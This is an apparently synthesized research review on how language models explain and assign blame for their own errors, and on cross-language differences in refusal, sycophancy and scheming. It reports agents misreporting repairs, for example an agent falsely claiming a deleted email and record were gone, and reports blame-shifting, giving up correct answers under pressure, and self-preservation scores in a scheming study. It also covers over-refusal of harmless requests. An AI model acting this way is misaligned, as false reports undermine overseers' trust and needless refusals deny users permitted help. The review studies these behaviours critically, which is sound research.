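The experiment should also record how the model describes the accident in its reasoning. A model that reads "she toppled the candle" but reasons in Spanish may restate it as the non-agentive *se le cayó la vela*. Grammar would then affect the verdict without any change to the prompt, which could explain part of the effect of reasoning language. Researchers could test this by counting agentive and non-agentive descriptions in the reasoning, then rewriting one kind as the other and letting the model continue to its verdict.

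## How models assign fault for their own errors

Suppose an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, deletes the wrong file, and the user asks what happened. If the agent replies, "I deleted it because your instructions were unclear," it admits to deleting the file and gives the unclear instructions as the cause. To find out whether that was the true cause, the user has to check the instructions and a record of what the agent did.

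A model can admit a real mistake but give a false reason for it, or apologise for something it never did. If it apologises whenever anyone complains, users can't tell from an apology whether it made a mistake.

### The agent's fault or someone else's

People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's, which psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models for it in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks and told it to leave the cause unclear. In one coding record, for example, the cause depends on what the user meant by "clean up". In half of the records, an agent worked for a human user. In the other half, one agent carried out another agent's plan.

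Each model read every record twice, once with instructions to reflect as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. Both times it had to choose between a cause inside the agent, such as faulty logic, and one outside it, such as vague instructions. The paper's counts give these rates for choosing the outside cause:

| Model | Human user: as the agent | Human user: as the auditor | Two agents: as the agent | Two agents: as the auditor |
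|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 4% | 63% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 20% | 65% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 8% | 68% | 47% |

Every model blamed outside causes more often when it played the agent. The gap averaged 15 percentage points in records with a human user and 20 points in records with two agents.

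Whether the other party was a human or another agent made a bigger difference. In the agent's role, the models blamed something outside the agent 23% of the time on average when they had worked for a human, and 62% when they had worked with another agent. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 records with a human user. If those records are as ambiguous as Li and colleagues intended, this looks more like reluctance to blame users than a judgment based on evidence. But the two sets of records describe different failures, and there may have been better grounds for blaming someone else in the failures between agents.

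The models were also playing a role and hadn't made any of these mistakes themselves. A model told to reflect as the agent may repeat what it has learned people say in that position. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own.

Ambiguous failures can test a model's consistency but not its accuracy. To test accuracy, Li and colleagues used two-step tasks in which one component retrieves evidence and an agent answers a question from it. The cause lay outside the agent if the necessary evidence was missing, but the agent was at fault if it had that evidence and still answered wrongly.

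They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason about such cases in three stages. It first gives the explanation that its role suggests, then challenges that explanation using the evidence, and finally settles on a verdict. The training rewarded verdicts that matched the known cause. The results below are for questions about financial reports and for database queries:

| | Correct verdicts: finance | Correct verdicts: databases | Blame shifted with role: finance | Blame shifted with role: databases |
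|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, two roles | 50.0% | 35.4% | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| Prompted to use the three stages | 57.6% | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Trained | 71.2% | 61.4% | 5.4% | 10.2% |

"Blame shifted with role" counts cases in which the model blamed something outside the agent when it played the agent, but blamed the agent when it played the reviewer. The training clearly helped, although the untrained model's bias came partly from its prompts, which asked for a defensive agent and a critical reviewer. The trained model still gave the wrong verdict in 29% of the financial cases and 39% of the database cases.

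### Explaining a wrong guess

In most conversations, the user points out a mistake and the model explains it in its own words, without being offered a choice between two causes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) collected 603 such explanations from six models. Each model read three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and matched them to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to one of the adults. Lee then revealed who had written each answer and asked the model what had led to its choices.

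Only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed something external, such as a misleading text, and three of those came from DeepSeek V4. The true rate is slightly higher, because the 603 include sessions in which the model had guessed correctly and had nothing to excuse. In the basic version of the task, these made up 83 of 219 sessions. Excluding a similar share of the 603 would raise the rate to only about 1%. Lee also counted excuses by searching for set phrases, which could miss subtler ones.

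This is compatible with the results on ambiguous failures. Lee's task had no vague instructions or missing evidence to blame, whereas Li, Wu and colleagues offered only two options, one of which was an outside cause.

DeepSeek's explanations were also the most self-critical. More than half of them used a form of the word "stereotype", usually, it seems, about its own reasoning. Yet it was the least accurate of the six models and the most confident. The accuracy and confidence figures come from the basic version of the task, in which random guessing would get a third of the matches right:

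| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-criticism doesn't track the quality of its judgment, but only DeepSeek's results support this. Among the other five models, the three more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often than the two less accurate ones, even though they had fewer mistakes to explain. DeepSeek's results show that a model can criticize itself fluently and still judge poorly. The study didn't test whether DeepSeek learns from its mistakes, because every session started afresh and it never got a second attempt after its explanation.

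The explanations may not be true either. Once a model is told that a teenager wrote the formal answer, it can infer, as a reader could, that age stereotypes are a likely reason for the wrong guess, without any access to what produced that guess.

### Whether the model names the real influence

Researchers can check a model's account by removing the supposed cause and asking again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this with user suggestions. They asked eleven frontier models factual questions along with a suggested answer, and told the models to end with a line stating what they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion but at most once in the four attempts without it.

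A truthful model would credit the influential suggestions and no others. The researchers scored this as

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

so a model that always or never credits the user scores 50%. Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, for a score of ½ × (71% + 35%) = 53%. The best model, GPT-5.5, credited 55% and 23%, for a score of 66%.

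A user's wrong suggestion can cause a model's wrong answer. When it does, "I relied on your suggestion" is true, even if it sounds like an excuse. A model that only apologises will seem more responsible but give a less accurate account of the error.

Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller open models on examples labelled with this removal test, which raised the balanced accuracy of the models' accounts from 49–80% to 85–90%. Another approach, training a model to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning, raised accuracy in the reasoning to 74% but left it at 50% in the final answer, so it would not help a user who reads only the final answer.

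### Reports that didn't match the facts

An agent's account of its own actions is easier to check because someone can look at the files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file systems and a chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Several of the agents' false reports came from Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

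In one case, a researcher who wasn't its owner asked Ash to keep a password secret and later to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup and claimed the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

In another, Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. When one of them complained, it correctly admitted the mistake and apologised. The researcher rejected each remedy and demanded a larger one. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said "the record is gone", but the names were still in its current conversation. It later explained the difference between its stored memory and the current conversation correctly, but by then this looked like an evasion. It also agreed to leave the server, until its owner told it to stay.

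An apology can also make an agent easier to manipulate. A researcher who wanted access to emails accused Ash of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. Under further pressure, it committed a real breach by handing over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and the text of nine.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, so these cases don't show how common false reports are. They also don't show an intention to deceive. Ash may have treated wiping its email setup as the same as deleting the email. Either way, the owner can't rely only on the agent's claim that it has repaired something.

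*From Apology to Action* (2026) examines repair more systematically, in strategic games between AI agents that could apologise and pay compensation. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation often coincided with cooperation by both sides. Across all the models, however, neither compensation nor cooperative language was consistently followed by better behaviour.

### No direct comparison across languages

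The language of a conversation might affect how models describe their own mistakes, just as it affected which of their own accidents bilinguals recalled. Searches of research papers found no study that compares models' accounts of their own errors across languages, but several studies come close to addressing one part of the question.

In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025), researchers confronted chatbots with answers that contradicted each other across languages. Gemini stood by both answers and denied that they were inconsistent three times, always in Japanese. Three cases are too few to establish that the language caused the denials, and the chatbots are now old.

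*Judging whether an answer is wrong.* Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, asked ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, whether their own answers were correct. They kept each answer fixed and put the request in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Hindi. They took the model's confidence from the scores it gave to "True" and "False" as its next word:

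confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(score for "True" − score for "False"))

The language of the request hardly affected how well the models separated their right answers from their wrong ones, but it did affect how confident they were. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 27 to 37 percentage points, and the language changed it by up to 4 points. Confidence in individual answers could change far more. One correct French answer got a confidence of 100% when the request was in English or French, and below 0.1% when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

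So a model might affirm an answer in one language and reject the same answer in another. But Yeom and colleagues measured a probability rather than what the models wrote. They also kept the words "True" and "False" in English throughout, which may have made the requests in other languages harder to interpret.

A model's written reasoning could reveal the cause of an error only if the answer depended on that reasoning. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, using four small open models and eight languages. They changed one word of the reasoning to its opposite. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the change affected the model's confidence in its answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, a low-resource language. They argue that a model ignores the changed word in English because it can recall the answer, but has to follow its reasoning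 in Yoruba. On questions that require calculation or logic, the effect didn't increase in this way.

A model's written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to its errors when it works in Yoruba than in English. The comparison is uneven, though, because only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were usable, compared with 97% of the English ones. Reasoning can also determine an answer and still omit something important. Resck and colleagues cite earlier multilingual work in which models almost never mentioned misleading hints planted by researchers.

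Asking for the explanation in English may not help a user who works in another language. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) reports that when models fact-checked non-English texts and explained their verdicts in English, the evidence they cited read better as a summary but had less influence on the verdicts. This was clearest for Hindi and Arabic. The models' accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that they had understood the texts.

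A direct study could combine these methods. Researchers would start with real mistakes with known causes, such as missing evidence or faulty reasoning, and keep the record of each mistake in one language. They would then ask the model what went wrong in English, Spanish, Japanese and a low-resource language, and score separately whether it admits the mistake, what it blames and whether that was the actual cause. They should also include some tasks the model did correctly, to measure how often it admits to mistakes it didn't make.

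### Giving up a correct answer

The nearest evidence on false confessions across languages comes from Pokharel and Agrawal's *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). They tested three models in six languages, using 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 100 from a test of academic subjects. They then challenged every answer, right or wrong, in four ways. The bluntest challenge was "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." The other three cited other people's disagreement, expressed doubt, or appealed to emotion.

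If a model had answered correctly and then changed its answer, it had in effect accepted a fault that it hadn't committed. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model abandoned, first on TruthfulQA and then on the academic test:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51% / 68% | 64% / 63% | 26% / 25% |
| Spanish | 46% / 69% | 30% / 40% | 19% / 14% |
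| French | 47% / 61% | 46% / 51% | 24% / 23% |
| Russian | 53% / 73% | 39% / 44% | 16% / 22% |
| Chinese | 48% / 61% | 22% / 32% | 20% / 27% |
| Japanese | 47% / 51% | 10% / 25% | 23% / 30% |

When challenged, Qwen abandoned correct answers most often in English, even though English was its most accurate language on both tests. On TruthfulQA, it did so in 180 of 280 challenges in English and 25 of 240 in Japanese, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

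No language had the same effect on all three models. Japanese challenges were the least effective against Qwen, but on the academic test they were the most effective against GPT-5.4 mini. This difference more likely comes from how each developer trained its model in each language than from a general feature of Japanese text, such as more frequent apologies, which would not easily explain opposite results. Pokharel and Agrawal didn't examine the training, however.

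The form of the challenge mattered too. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 39% of its correct TruthfulQA answers when the user flatly called them incorrect, and 13% to 17% under the other kinds of pressure. Differences between languages might therefore also come from how the challenge is translated. If the Japanese translation of "That is incorrect" sounds milder than the English, a model might resist it more often for that reason alone.

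The test recorded whether models changed their answers, but not what they said about the change. A model could apologise and repeat the same answer, or change its answer without admitting an error. The experiment also had no neutral follow-up, such as asking the question again, so some of the changes may be random variation. Being told that a wrong answer is wrong is a good reason to reconsider it, so a model that then drops the answer may be correcting itself properly rather than showing what Pokharel and Agrawal call "uninformed deference".

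### How wording about an AI affects readers

The grammar of a report may also influence whom people blame when an AI makes a mistake. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment in which 122 students in South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one.

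In one version of the story, "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the story presented the chatbot as something a company had designed. The students rated, from 1 to 100, how responsible the chatbot, the company and the patients were.

The chatbot's average rating was 49.9 when the wording made it the agent and 49.1 when it didn't, so the wording had almost no overall effect. But students who reported little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible after reading the agentive version, while those with more experience did not (*p* = 0.032 for this difference). The researchers suggest that people who don't know how a chatbot works are more likely to accept how the wording portrays it.

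Experience made a larger difference than wording. The least experienced quarter of students gave the chatbot an average of 59.6, compared with 33.8 from the most experienced quarter. The sample was small for detecting whether one group responds to wording more than another, and the result needs replication.

The two versions differ in more than grammar. Only one uses the word "error", and only one has the chatbot "try" to give accurate advice. The other version is a passive that names the chatbot, unlike a non-agentive description such as "the vase broke". The experiment therefore only loosely extends the restaurant-fire results to AI.

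Its findings about the company are harder to interpret. The researchers report that the agentive wording reduced the company's responsibility, which would matter for firms that describe their products as independent agents. Yet the company's average rating was slightly higher after the agentive version, at 72 compared with 69. Their statistical model also accounts for experience, so both results can be right, but they give little reason to think that the wording makes companies seem less responsible.

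### What people want from a chatbot's apology

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies for three mistakes: a wrong reservation time, an invented research paper, and career advice based on a gender stereotype. The researchers wrote the apologies, so the study measures readers' preferences, not what models usually say. Every apology came with the same correction. One kind contained only "I'm sorry", another contained an explanation of the cause, and a third contained sympathy for the harm.

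People preferred the explanation overall, especially for the reservation mistake, where the chatbot said it hadn't accounted for the time zone. For the invented paper, none of the differences was clearly significant. For the career advice, people preferred sympathy. In the explanation for that mistake, the chatbot called its assumption biased and traced it to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought it was trying to shift the blame. Across all three mistakes, about 12% of the people who rejected an explanation complained of excuses or blame-shifting.

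The explanation about training data may well have been true. A developer who trains a model to give the apologies people like best could therefore teach it to leave out real causes that sound like excuses. The model could instead accept responsibility first and then give the cause, which is close to what Ashktorab and colleagues recommend for biased answers.

The best way for a model to admit an error may differ between languages. A Spanish-speaking chatbot could say *borré el archivo*, "I deleted the file", or use the *se* form for accidents, *se me borró el archivo*, roughly "the file got deleted on me". Spanish speakers might accept the second form from a chatbot as they would from a person, or they might feel that a program should not call its errors accidents. An experiment could test this by showing them both versions of the same apology.

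## Differences in safety behaviour across languages and what they imply for alignment

Alignment training shapes what a model refuses as well as how it apologises. A model might refuse to help with a crime when asked in English but help when asked in Slovenian, or it might refuse harmless questions in Punjabi. Several studies from 2026 measured such differences, but none tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the patterns are more useful than the exact rates.

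### The same request in twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts, a quarter of them harmless, about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health. Native speakers translated all 500 into 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The answers to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

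Twelve matching labels is a demanding standard, so this result doesn't necessarily mean near-total inconsistency. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting its prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only 0.84¹² ≈ 12% of the time.

In a sample of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If such errors were independent, a model that behaved identically in every language would get 12 matching labels for only about 22% of prompts (0.88¹² ≈ 0.22).

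The labels also overlapped, because the instructions counted an "appropriate refusal" as safe, so GPT-4o could label the same refusal either "safe" or "refusal". The researchers also cut answers off at 200 tokens, and GPT-4o labelled one Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete. Many models need more tokens to say the same thing in Kannada or Odia than in Hindi, so the cut-off may have made some languages look worse.

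Some of the differences are too large to explain this way. Mistral 7B refused 62% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi and 30% in Bengali. The model mattered even more than the language, since 1% of Grok-3's answers were unsafe compared with 50% of Qwen1.5's. Qwen1.5's share of safe answers varied least across languages, but only because few of its answers were safe in any language (5% overall).

### How far English training carries over

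If developers do most of their alignment training in English, safety in other languages depends partly on how well that training carries over. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with RefusEU, a new dataset covering 12 European languages. They took versions of two Llama models that lacked working safeguards and trained them to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer for the same harmful request. They varied only the training languages, then tested the models on 1,400 new harmful requests per language.

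| Training languages | Training pairs | Harmful answers, Llama 8B | Harmful answers, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

After training in English alone, the larger model gave almost no harmful answers in English, but it still gave them to 20% of requests in Slovenian and 14% in Slovak. Most of the effect of English training did carry over, since the model had originally answered 73% of the harmful requests in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages reduced the rates to 1.5% in Slovenian and 0.7% in Slovak.

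The smaller model doesn't fit this pattern. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training in all 12 languages worked best for both models, but their figures show that the smaller one gave fewer harmful answers after training in English alone. However, after that training it often stopped replying in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so a Slovak user might have received a proper refusal in English.

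Transfer between languages was also lopsided when the smaller model was trained on one language at a time. The model gave harmful answers to 6% of requests in Latvian after training in English, but to 35% of requests in English and 8% in Latvian after training in Latvian. Closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech, tended to have similar results.

Training in all 12 languages used 12 times as many examples as training in English alone, so some of the larger model's improvement could come from the extra examples rather than the extra languages. Comparing training on 2,889 English pairs with training on 2,889 pairs spread across all 12 languages would separate the two effects.

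Multilingual training hardly affected the models' general knowledge. The larger model's average score on a multilingual knowledge test went from 73.0% to 72.7%, and the smaller one's from 52.4% to 52.0%. Grammar and word choice got somewhat worse, mostly in the languages with less training text. The tests didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can't show whether the models had learned to refuse too much.

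### The cost to harmless questions

Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, but a cautious model might refuse or give a vague answer. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used 300 questions of this kind in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For each of four models, they compared the normal version with one that lacked its safety behaviour, and had GPT-5 mini judge which answer was more helpful. They defined

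safety cost = share of comparisons won by the version without safety behaviour

and subtracted the English figure from the figure for each other language. A positive gap means that safety training cost users of that language more than it cost English speakers.

| Model | Average gap to English | Gap when both answers were similar in length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
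| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who don't use English are "consistently" worse off. This holds for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama 3.3 showed almost no difference between English and other languages, and Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that has less effect outside English, which would make the model more willing to answer both harmless and harmful questions.

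"Cost" is also a slightly misleading word here, because in a check on three of the models, the judge found the normal, safety-trained versions more helpful overall in all four languages, though by a smaller margin outside English. They won 68% of comparisons in English, 64% in Chinese, 59% in Thai and 56% in Korean. The comparison versions may have been worse in ways unrelated to safety.

Refusals accounted for only part of the gap. On two of the three question sets, the two versions refused about equally often, but the safety-trained one could still give less practical detail, so counting refusals alone would miss this difference.

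Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model in the same way, except that one learned from 20,000 English safety examples and the other from 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. A safety cost of 50% would mean that the copies were equally helpful. It was 58% in English and averaged 42% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, so the English safety examples made the model less helpful in English but not in the other four languages. This supports the finding from the larger RefusEU model that the effects of English safety training only partly carry over to other languages.

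### Agreeing with users in 38 languages

Sycophancy is a different kind of failure, because the model may break no rule and simply tell users that they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. The models didn't write anything. For each opinion, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated which the model found more likely:

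score of a reply = (1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the reply. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the agreeing reply scored higher.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 least-served languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
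| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models did worst in the least-served languages, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Sarvam-M, designed for Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group as in the high-resource one, but its rate nearly tripled in the least-served group.

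A model that couldn't understand either reply and chose at random would score 50%. Most of the rates in the last column are fairly close to that, so the models may no longer be distinguishing agreement from disagreement, rather than being eager to please. The increase was also about as large for harmless topics as for dangerous ones. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training offers no extra protection where it matters most, but poor comprehension could also explain it.

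On the most dangerous topics, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, a rate that random choice can't explain. The wording of the prepared replies could partly explain this preference, if the agreeing ones happened to use more common words.

Sycophancy was also higher in languages whose words a model splits into more tokens. The study describes this as causal evidence, but it is only a correlation, and those languages also have less training text, which could explain the difference. The measure of splitting is questionable too, because it counts tokens between spaces, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put a space between every word.

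Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, let models write their own answers. They presented 353 opinions about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism as the view of "one of my friends" and asked whether the model agreed. The table shows how many opinions each model agreed with:

| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
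|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 73 | 160 | 126 |
| Chinese | 29 | 63 | 151 |
| English | 11 | 63 | 39 |
| French | 42 | 62 | 153 |
| Portuguese | 20 | 37 | 7 |
| Spanish | 14 | 87 | 123 |

A shortage of training text doesn't explain these results well, because Gemini agreed with 153 opinions in French and only 7 in Portuguese, and both languages have plenty of text. Small differences in translation may have contributed. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, the English answer option is "agree", while the Arabic one means "I agree".

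The answers may not show sycophancy. The opinion belonged to a friend, so a model was less likely to agree just to flatter the user, and may have agreed with the opinion itself. When a model agreed only in Arabic, the opinion was often against feminism or abortion. A sycophantic model would agree with people on both sides, so this pattern looks more like a change in the model's stated views. A better test would present each opinion and its opposite, and count how often the model agrees with both.

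The results on how often models abandoned correct answers were also mixed, since Qwen gave in to challenges most often in English. So sycophancy does not consistently increase as training text becomes scarcer. The increase is clearest in languages that the models handle very poorly, where sycophancy is also hardest to distinguish from confusion.

### Scheming and scarce training text

Scheming means covertly pursuing one's own goals while appearing to cooperate. In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for scheming in six languages. One AI system held long conversations with the model to draw out bad behaviour, and another rated the transcripts from 1 to 10 on five behaviours, including deception and emotional manipulation.

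| Language | Average score |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.06 |
| English | 2.08 |
| Spanish | 2.63 |
| Arabic | 2.64 |
| Portuguese | 2.65 |
| Vietnamese | 3.16 |

The last four languages scored 34% higher on average than the first two, a gap of 0.7 points near the bottom of a ten-point scale.

Much of the gap between the two groups comes from one category, self-preservation, without which it falls from 34% to 18%. The model scored 4.4 on self-preservation in Vietnamese and 3.4 in Spanish, but 1.0, the minimum, in English, Chinese and Arabic. These scores appear to be averages over only about five scenarios. Another category, encouraging a user's delusions, is closer to sycophancy than to scheming.

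The statistical test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Truong and colleagues shuffled the 30 scores (six languages times five categories) at random and found that chance would produce such a large gap about 2% of the time. But the five scores for Vietnamese aren't independent evidence about scarce training text, because they all come from the same language. It would be better to shuffle whole languages. There are only

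6! / (2! × 4!) = 15

ways to choose two languages out of six, so even the most extreme result has a probability of 1/15, or about 7%. Six languages divided in this way can't meet the usual 5% threshold, whatever the scores are.

Qwen's developers haven't published how much of the training text was in each language. The researchers inferred that English and Chinese dominate, and treated the other four languages as a single group. English and Chinese probably also received the most alignment training, so the study can't separate the effect of alignment training from the effect of the amount of text. The AI system that rated the transcripts may also have been stricter in some languages. A convincing test would need many more languages, several models and published figures for each language's share of the training text.

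### What an English safety test can't show

The RefusEU study also tested the standard release of Llama 3.1 8B, with its original safeguards. It gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests in English, 34% in Slovenian and 35% in Latvian. A developer who had tested only in English would have greatly underestimated how often the model gives harmful answers to Latvian users.

Large gaps between languages are avoidable, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests in each of the 12 languages. It almost always refused in English, though, whatever the user's language. Nobody could have predicted from the English results alone which of the two models would stay safe in Latvian. The persona study suggests one reason for such gaps. The assistant's character inside the model tended to differ more from the English version in languages with less text.

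An average over languages can also hide the problem. Llama 3.1 8B's average across all 12 languages was 10%, which represents neither its English nor its Latvian behaviour. Developers should report each language separately and say which ones they haven't tested. They should also report refusals of harmless requests alongside harmful answers, because a model could avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request.

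### Why a shift in refusal says little about blame

There is little evidence that a model that refuses less in some language also judges people differently in that language. That link would probably exist if all these differences were one problem, in which models simply behave differently outside English.

Refusals seem to weaken mainly in languages where a model has had little text or safety training, such as Slovenian or Latvian. But verdicts of fault also shifted between English and Chinese, although both languages have a great deal of training text and their scores in the scheming study were nearly equal. These findings come from different models and tests, but they show that a verdict can shift even when training text is plentiful.

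Refusing a dangerous request also requires a different ability from judging a quarrel, because the model has to recognise the danger rather than weigh facts and excuses that the user has already supplied. A model's failure to recognise a dangerous request in Latvian is therefore no reason to expect more lenient verdicts in that language. If the model understands the story poorly, its verdicts could become harsher, milder or just more random.

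Some causes could still affect both refusals and blame. If a model becomes more accommodating in a particular language, it might help with more harmful requests and also accept more excuses. Researchers could test this by measuring refusals and blame in the same models across, say, 30 languages and checking whether the two are correlated. Until someone does, studies of refusals are weak evidence about blame, and vice versa.

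### Whether the verdict should be the same in every language

Suppose two drivers collide and send the same account to their insurer's AI system, one in English and the other in Spanish. If the system blames the first driver when the account is in English and the second when it is in Spanish, the outcome depends on whose message it uses. That is unfair, because the collision is the same. It also makes the system unpredictable, and a bilingual driver could try both languages and submit whichever answer is more favourable.

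The opposing argument starts from the fact that words which translate each other don't always mean quite the same thing. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* gives an example from earlier research on people. In one case, someone who has never skied studies textbooks and videos about skiing. Only 19% of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers. In another case, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. Here, 79% of English speakers said that the person knows how to sing well, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers.

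The paper argues that both groups are right, because the Japanese translation of "knows how to" expresses a different concept. If so, a model that answers "no" about the skier in English and "yes" in Japanese is using both languages correctly, and one that gives the same answer in both must be misusing one of them.

The researchers put such cases to four chatbots in 2024, usually five times each. ChatGPT answered "no" to almost everything, so it was consistent across languages but disagreed with most Japanese speakers about the skier and most English speakers about the singer. Microsoft's Copilot, built on the same model, mostly agreed with the speakers of each language. The researchers suspect the two companies had different aims in training, but couldn't confirm it. When they pointed out the conflict to Copilot, it conceded that its answers were inconsistent instead of defending the difference.

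Making answers consistent across languages may also favour English. The paper notes that models seem to rely on English internally even when they work in another language. A developer who trains a model to give the same answer in every language could therefore end up giving Japanese speakers the English answer translated into Japanese.

This is a good reason not to demand identical answers to every question, but before applying it to blame, somebody would have to show that Japanese speakers use *sekinin*, "responsibility", for different cases than English speakers use "fault". There is little research on whether speakers of different languages blame differently, so developers don't yet know what following each language's usage would require. A difference in usage also wouldn't settle the collision case, because the insurer has to decide who pays, and it can put that question in the terms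 of the policy, which are the same for both drivers.

### When a difference doesn't reflect the speakers

Respect for a language's speakers can justify different verdicts in that language only if the differences match what those speakers think. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, checked whether a model's answers match speakers' moral attitudes. They asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions from two international surveys about how justifiable actions such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence are, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). They asked the questions in each country's survey languages and compared the model's answers with those of people there.

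The model's answers varied with the language, but they didn't reproduce the differences between countries. They matched people's views best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Countries differ widely on matters such as abortion, homosexuality and divorce, yet the model's answers stayed close to the range found in Western countries. People nearly everywhere said political violence was hard to justify, but the model's answers on it varied more than theirs.

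The paper contradicts itself on whether the model was stricter or more permissive than people outside the West on some topics, so its finding about the amount of variation is more reliable than its claims about direction. It also tested only one small model, from 2024. Still, it shows why variation alone is not evidence of cultural sensitivity, since a model that answers differently in Arabic and English may not reflect the views of either language's speakers.

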